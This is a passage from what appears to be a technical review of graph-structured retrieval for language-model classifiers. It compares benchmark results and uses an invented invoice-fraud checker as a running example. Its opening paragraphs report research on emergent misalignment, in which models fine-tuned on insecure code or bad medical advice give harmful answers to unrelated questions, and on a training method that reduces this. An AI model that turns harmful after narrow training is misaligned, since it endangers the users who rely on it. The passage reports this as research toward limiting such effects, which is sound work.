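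The researchers tested whether narrow training affected answers on unrelated subjects. After a 32-billion-parameter model received ordinary training to write insecure code, 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, which roughly means harmful or ill-intentioned. GRASP reduced this to zero, while success at the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

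In the third test, training a model on financial posts from mostly right-leaning writers shifted its political answers to the right. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary training but only to 0.397 with GRASP. With GRASP, the quality of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.77 after ordinary training and 1.69 for the untrained model.

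These tests show that GRASP can limit unwanted side effects, but none of them evaluates a classifier on inputs where a layout cue and the correct label disagree. A task with only two labels may also be too simple for the method, because the strongest direction could represent the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before removing it. The method also needs two rounds of training and access to the model's weights.

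Other training remedies come closer to meeting one requirement or the other. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on data that its method had debiased. Accuracy improved on all its transfer test sets and held steady on familiar data, but these tests again did not involve retrieval. A model free of instinctive shortcuts could still acquire one from its prompt. In SURE, Yang and colleagues trained a model with retrieved passages, but to answer questions rather than assign labels.

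## What graph-structured context changes

Retrieved material can be a graph, which is a set of entities, such as suppliers and orders, with named links between them. For the invoice checker, links could supply facts that a similar-looking invoice doesn't contain, such as which bank account belongs to a supplier. Several studies report large gains over flat retrieval, which returns separate texts, but most of them changed the facts in the prompt as well as their structure.

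### From records to a graph and back to text

Most systems have a language model read each record and write its facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as "order 4471", "placed with" and "Oakfield". Heads and tails become nodes, and relations become links. Language models can miss entities or invent them, so *AGRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects entities statistically, picking words and short phrases that are frequent in one passage and rare in the others. A language model then looks only for relations between them. AGRAG also adds each passage as a node linked to the entities it contains. A company that keeps its orders in a database can copy the links from there instead of extracting them.

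To select a subgraph, a system first finds the nodes or triples that match the input, often by comparing vectors as a dense retriever does. AGRAG, like the earlier HippoRAG systems, then spreads a score outwards from these starting points using personalised PageRank:

$$s_v = (1-d)\,p_v + d\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{s_u}{|N(u)|}$$

Here $s_v$ is the score of node $v$, and $p_v$ is its starting weight, which is zero except at the starting points. $N(u)$ is the set of nodes linked to $u$, and AGRAG sets $d$ to 0.5. Each node passes on half its score, split equally among its neighbours. A node two or three links from a starting point can therefore score well even if its text doesn't resemble the input.

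Suppose an invoice checker splits the score a supplier passes on equally among the supplier's 100 links, one to its registered bank account and most of the others to old invoices. The account receives 1% of that score, no more than any old invoice does, so a checker that keeps only a few nodes could easily leave it out. AGRAG also considers relevance, giving a link a smaller penalty if its triple resembles the input. It connects the matched triples with the smallest total penalty it can, then adds neighbouring nodes whose penalty is low relative to their score.

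Finally, the system writes the subgraph into the prompt. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (Islam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) writes each triple as a line of text, with at most 25 triples per prompt. HippoRAG returns the original passages it scores highest, and Microsoft's GraphRAG summarises clusters of related nodes. In each case, the language model receives text and has to infer any structure from the words.

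### An invoice that looks right but has the wrong links

Suppose the checker receives an invoice for office chairs on the usual template of Oakfield, an invented regular supplier. A dense retriever would probably return eight valid Oakfield invoices. A graph could supply these facts instead:

| Head | Relation | Tail | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New invoice | names as supplier | Oakfield | The invoice |
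| New invoice | cites | Order 4471 | The invoice |
| New invoice | requests payment to | Account B | The invoice |
| Order 4471 | placed with | Oakfield | Order register |
| Delivery 88 | fulfils | Order 4471 | Warehouse records |
| Oakfield | is paid through | Account A | Supplier file |

The company ordered the chairs from Oakfield and received them, so the first two checks succeed, but the bank account is wrong. The company owes Oakfield, not whoever holds account B, and a fraudster may have copied a genuine invoice and changed the account. The checker would also have to confirm that no paid invoice already cites order 4471.

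An invoice cannot pass these checks just by following a familiar template, provided that the last three facts come from the company's own records. If a language model instead extracted suppliers' bank accounts from incoming invoices, the fraudster's invoice would itself add a link between Oakfield and account B, and it would pass the check.

The advantage comes from the facts, since six sentences with the same content would allow the same check, as would a database query with no language model. A graph is useful mainly if it helps the system find the facts or helps the model combine them.

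### Grading short science answers

The largest reported gain on a task close to classification comes from Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat to Structural*. Their system grades students' short answers to six science tasks on three dimensions: knowledge of the content, scientific practices (mainly reasoning and argument), and concepts that cut across fields. They compared no retrieval, flat retrieval of scoring rubrics by vector similarity, HippoRAG, and Microsoft's GraphRAG. They don't name the language model they used for grading.

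The table shows accuracy in percent. The first results column is for scientific practices on a soap-making task, and the others are averages over all six tasks.

| Retrieval | Soap task, practices | Practices | Content | Cross-cutting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 30.9 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Flat | 6.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 | 32.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 67.4 | 53.5 | 72.0 | 65.8 |
| HippoRAG | 84.8 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 69.3 |

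The rise from 4.3% to 84.8% compares HippoRAG with no retrieval, so it combines the effect of retrieving anything with the effect of the graph. Comparing HippoRAG with flat retrieval isolates the effect of the graph. On the soap task, HippoRAG's gain over flat retrieval is 78.3 points, almost as large as its gain over no retrieval, but the average gain for scientific practices over all six tasks is 32.7 points. On one task, flat retrieval scored slightly higher on scientific practices than HippoRAG, 54.5% to 52.3%, while Microsoft's system scored 40.9%.

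The model's 4.3% accuracy without retrieval is suspiciously low. Chu and colleagues describe two scores for this dimension of the soap task, 0 for an answer that only describes what happened and 1 for one that explains it. If those are the only scores, guessing would be right about half the time, so the model must have been wrong in a consistent direction. Chu and colleagues found that it too often scored answers as explanations. Most of the correct scores were therefore probably 0, and a grader that gave every answer a 0 might well have beaten HippoRAG. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the retrieved material helped the model distinguish the two kinds of answer or just changed its usual score from 1 to 0.

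One of the paper's case studies is also consistent with the copying effect. A student wrote that the "salubility" of a substance changed, and HippoRAG retrieved a nearly identical example, including the misspelling, with a score of 0. The model could have graded this answer correctly by repeating the example's score.

The flat and graph prompts also differed in content. According to Chu and colleagues, HippoRAG supplied examples of both scores, while the flat system did not. The gain over flat retrieval may therefore come from better examples, which a different flat retriever might also have found.

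The samples were also small, with fewer than 50 answers per task, judging by the percentages. For the first task, the percentages correspond to 30 answers for the systems without a graph and 37 for those with one, so the two groups apparently graded different sets of answers.

### Sorting texts into categories

AGRAG's developers tested text classification directly, using Qwen2.5-14B on two datasets. WOS contains scientific abstracts to sort by field, and IFS-Rel contains sentences to sort by the relation they express. HippoRAG2 is a later version of HippoRAG.

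| System | WOS accuracy | WOS tokens per query | IFS-Rel accuracy | IFS-Rel tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | 23.7% | 7,321 | 35.1% | 4,537 |
| HippoRAG2 | 42.4% | 5,159 | 38.9% | 2,542 |
| AGRAG | 43.8% | 4,071 | 40.3% | 1,983 |

Three other graph systems did worse than flat retrieval on IFS-Rel, so a graph doesn't guarantee an improvement. The two that did best also had an advantage unrelated to links, because their prompts listed the retrieved labels as candidates, while the flat prompt gave the full retrieved texts. A short list of likely labels makes a task with many categories easier, as it did in SLKR, and it also makes copying easier.

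AGRAG and HippoRAG2 both used candidate lists, so comparing them is more informative about AGRAG's subgraph. AGRAG scored 1.4 points higher on each dataset. Wang and colleagues credit the subgraph for this lead, but they tested AGRAG without its full subgraph only on question answering and writing tasks. They also left GPT-4o out of the classification test because running it on WOS would have cost over $7,000.

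### Anomalies in text and anomalies in links

*LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the benefit depends on the kind of fault. In a text-attributed graph, every node has a text, such as a paper's abstract, and the links might be citations. The researchers planted two main kinds of anomaly in four such graphs. For a contextual anomaly, they had a language model rewrite a node's text so that its subject no longer fitted the node's neighbours. For a structural anomaly, they chose nodes at random and linked them all to one another.

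They compared graph neural networks, which compute directly on the links, with language models that read a description of the node and its surroundings. The table shows the AUC, here the probability that an anomalous node gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. For each case, it gives the best of six graph neural networks and DeepSeek-V3, which was usually the best of four language models.

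| Dataset | Contextual: graph network | Contextual: DeepSeek-V3 | Structural: graph network | Structural: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.688 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| CiteSeer | 0.700 | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.849 |
| PubMed | 0.647 | 0.885 | 0.906 | 0.593 |
| WikiCS | 0.647 | 0.919 | 0.672 | 0.592 |

The language model was much better at detecting off-topic texts, and the graph networks were better at detecting odd links. When the researchers planted both kinds of anomaly in the same graph, the best graph network beat the best language model on all four datasets.

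Unusually, this system retrieves only once, when a language model reads four research papers and condenses their definitions of anomalies into guidelines. Every prompt includes these guidelines but no labelled examples, so there are no retrieved labels to copy. On Cora, the guidelines helped considerably with structural anomalies, especially for DeepSeek-V3, but only slightly with contextual ones. Xu and colleagues think this is because a model can recognise a text on the wrong subject without help but needs a definition to know which patterns of links are abnormal. A prompt written by a human expert did even better on structural anomalies.

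In the invoice checker, a bill for goods that a supplier doesn't normally sell resembles a contextual anomaly, and a payment to the wrong account is a fault in the links. But the wrong account is easier to find than the planted structural anomalies, because finding it requires comparing two account numbers instead of judging a whole pattern.

### When flat retrieval does as well or better

Comparisons on question answering are less favourable to graphs. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer et al., 2025) tested flat and graph systems under the same conditions, with passages of about 256 tokens, ten retrieved items by default and Llama-3.1-8B as the main model. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o-mini on questions about old novels and medical guidelines. The table compares flat retrieval with HippoRAG2, one of the strongest graph systems in both studies.

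| Study | Test | Metric | Flat | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Single-step questions | F1 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Han and colleagues | Multi-step questions, HotpotQA | F1 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Han and colleagues | Multi-step questions, MultiHop-RAG | Accuracy | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Simple facts, novels | Accuracy | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Complex reasoning, novels | Accuracy | 42.9 | 53.4 |
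| Xiang and colleagues | Simple facts, medicine | Accuracy | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Complex reasoning, medicine | Accuracy | 58.6 | 62.0 |

Graph retrieval mostly helped when an answer required several connected facts. Prompt length probably doesn't explain its advantage on the novels, where HippoRAG2 averaged 1,008 tokens and flat retrieval averaged 879. Some other graph systems used far more, up to 331,375 tokens for one version of Microsoft's GraphRAG.

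Four of the six graph systems that Han and colleagues tested on MultiHop-RAG did worse than flat retrieval on questions that the stored documents couldn't answer. Flat retrieval correctly responded that the information was insufficient 96.0% of the time and HippoRAG2 85.7%, while Microsoft's system scored only 19.3% when it retrieved general summaries. The other two graph systems, which retrieve triples with or without their source text, scored 98.7% and 97.3% but did much worse than flat retrieval on the questions that had answers. The low scores are worrying for an invoice checker, which has to notice when nothing in the company's records supports an invoice.

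Islam and colleagues found a larger advantage for vector retrieval over graph retrieval when they tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on questions about security in small businesses. The store held 31 documents. Completeness, the share of the reference answer's important points that a response covered, was 0.45 to 0.46 with vector retrieval and 0.20 to 0.31 with the graph. Context relevance, the similarity between the question and the retrieved material, was 0.94 with vector retrieval and about 0.24 with the graph.

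Both measures somewhat favor the vector system. The graph system could write at most 128 tokens and four sentences, while the vector system could write 512 tokens, so the graph system had less room for a complete answer. Context relevance measures resemblance to the question, which vector retrieval selects for. In the invoice example, the record of Oakfield's bank account would score poorly even though it determines the label.

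### Whether models use the links or only the words

Better results with a graph don't prove that the model used the graph's structure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs* by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B classify papers from citation networks by subject, given each paper's text and information about the papers linked to it.

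In the first test, the researchers deleted the wording that described the links but kept the neighbours' titles and any labels. When the prompt gave the titles of directly linked papers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on papers from 2023 was 71.1% with this wording and 70.9% without it. When the prompt also gave their labels, accuracy was 67.3% with the wording and 69.1% without it. Across five kinds of prompt, removing the wording never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

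In the second test, the researchers rewired the links at random. Graph neural networks lost 5.55 points on average, while the language models lost 0.25. In one exception, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the 2023 papers fell from 47.6% to 41.3% when they connected the direct neighbours in a chain.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models process the prompt as a paragraph with extra keywords. Linked papers helped because they often contained phrases related to the right subject. The links themselves may matter little for this task, since the titles of a paper's neighbours are informative however they are connected. The invoice example is different because "Oakfield is paid through account A" and "Oakfield is paid through account B" contain nearly the same words but lead to opposite labels.

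Later models can follow links to some extent when the task requires it. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random graphs of 10 to 20 nodes described in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83.1% of the time about whether two nodes were connected, where guessing would score 50%. It found the shortest path between nodes in 39.2% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 41.7%. A model that ignored the links could not have achieved these scores. Checking an invoice requires only a few known links, which should be easier than searching a graph for the shortest path. None of the models named in these studies is among the strongest of 2026.

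### New shortcuts from linked nodes

A model can copy the labels of linked nodes just as it can copy the labels of similar texts. On Cora, a citation network, Wang and colleagues gave models a paper's text and its neighbours' texts, with or without the neighbours' subject labels. Adding the labels raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 39.5% to 77.5% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 58.4% to 83.0%. The researchers added the prompts without labels because they thought the labels might make the task too simple.

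These gains show that the labels influenced the answers, but not that the models only copied them. A paper usually cites others in its own field, so its neighbours' labels are evidence of its own label. The neighbours' texts also helped on their own, since Llama-3.2-3B scored only 24.7% without any neighbours. Linked invoices are less reliable evidence. If the graph connects the new invoice through Oakfield to 97 old invoices labelled "valid", those labels may outweigh the one link that reveals the wrong account. A vote among the labels of linked nodes would be a useful baseline, like the nearest-neighbour vote.

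Another possible shortcut is to count links. Large, established suppliers have many, so a model might treat a well-connected invoice as trustworthy and a new supplier's invoice as suspicious. This is consistent with a result from Xu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini had an AUC on structural anomalies of 0.347 on Cora and 0.278 on PubMed. Both are well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model tended to give the planted anomalies lower anomaly scores than normal nodes. The anomalies had extra links, and the model may have treated these as a sign of normality. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary the number of links while changing nothing else.

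The third risk is that a model treats a missing link as a fault. Registers can be incomplete, and extraction can also miss facts that the documents contain. Only about 66% of answer entities appeared in the graphs that Han and colleagues examined. The problem is worse for checks that need several links. If extraction captures each of four necessary links 90% of the time, independently, it captures all four for only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of valid invoices. A checker that required every link would reject the other 34%.

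A system can also hide the fact that a link is truly missing. When Islam and colleagues' system finds no matching facts, it loosens the search terms, and if that fails, it retrieves facts from a broad search of the graph. This may help with general questions, but in the invoice checker, a false order number might retrieve facts about other orders, which the model could take as support for the invoice.

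### What a fair test has to hold fixed

To find out whether graph structure makes a classifier less dependent on shortcuts, researchers would have to separate the structure from everything that usually changes with it:

- **Facts supplied:** Both prompts should contain the same facts, once as triples and once as ordinary sentences. If the results are equal, any benefit of a graph in practice comes from finding better facts. To test that separately, the flat retriever needs access to the same records, including the order register and the supplier file.
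- **Prompt length:** The prompts should have about the same number of tokens, and the model should have the same limit on its answer.
- **Labels shown:** Both prompts should show the same labels for the same records, or none. Otherwise, a graph that happens to retrieve more labels of the correct class will look better at reasoning.

The choice of test inputs also matters. GRACE gave its models a description of each program's structure, but their pairwise accuracy was still low. For invoices, a good minimal pair would be two invoices that have the same supplier, template and order and differ only in the bank account. The researchers could also run the altered-label test on the linked invoices.
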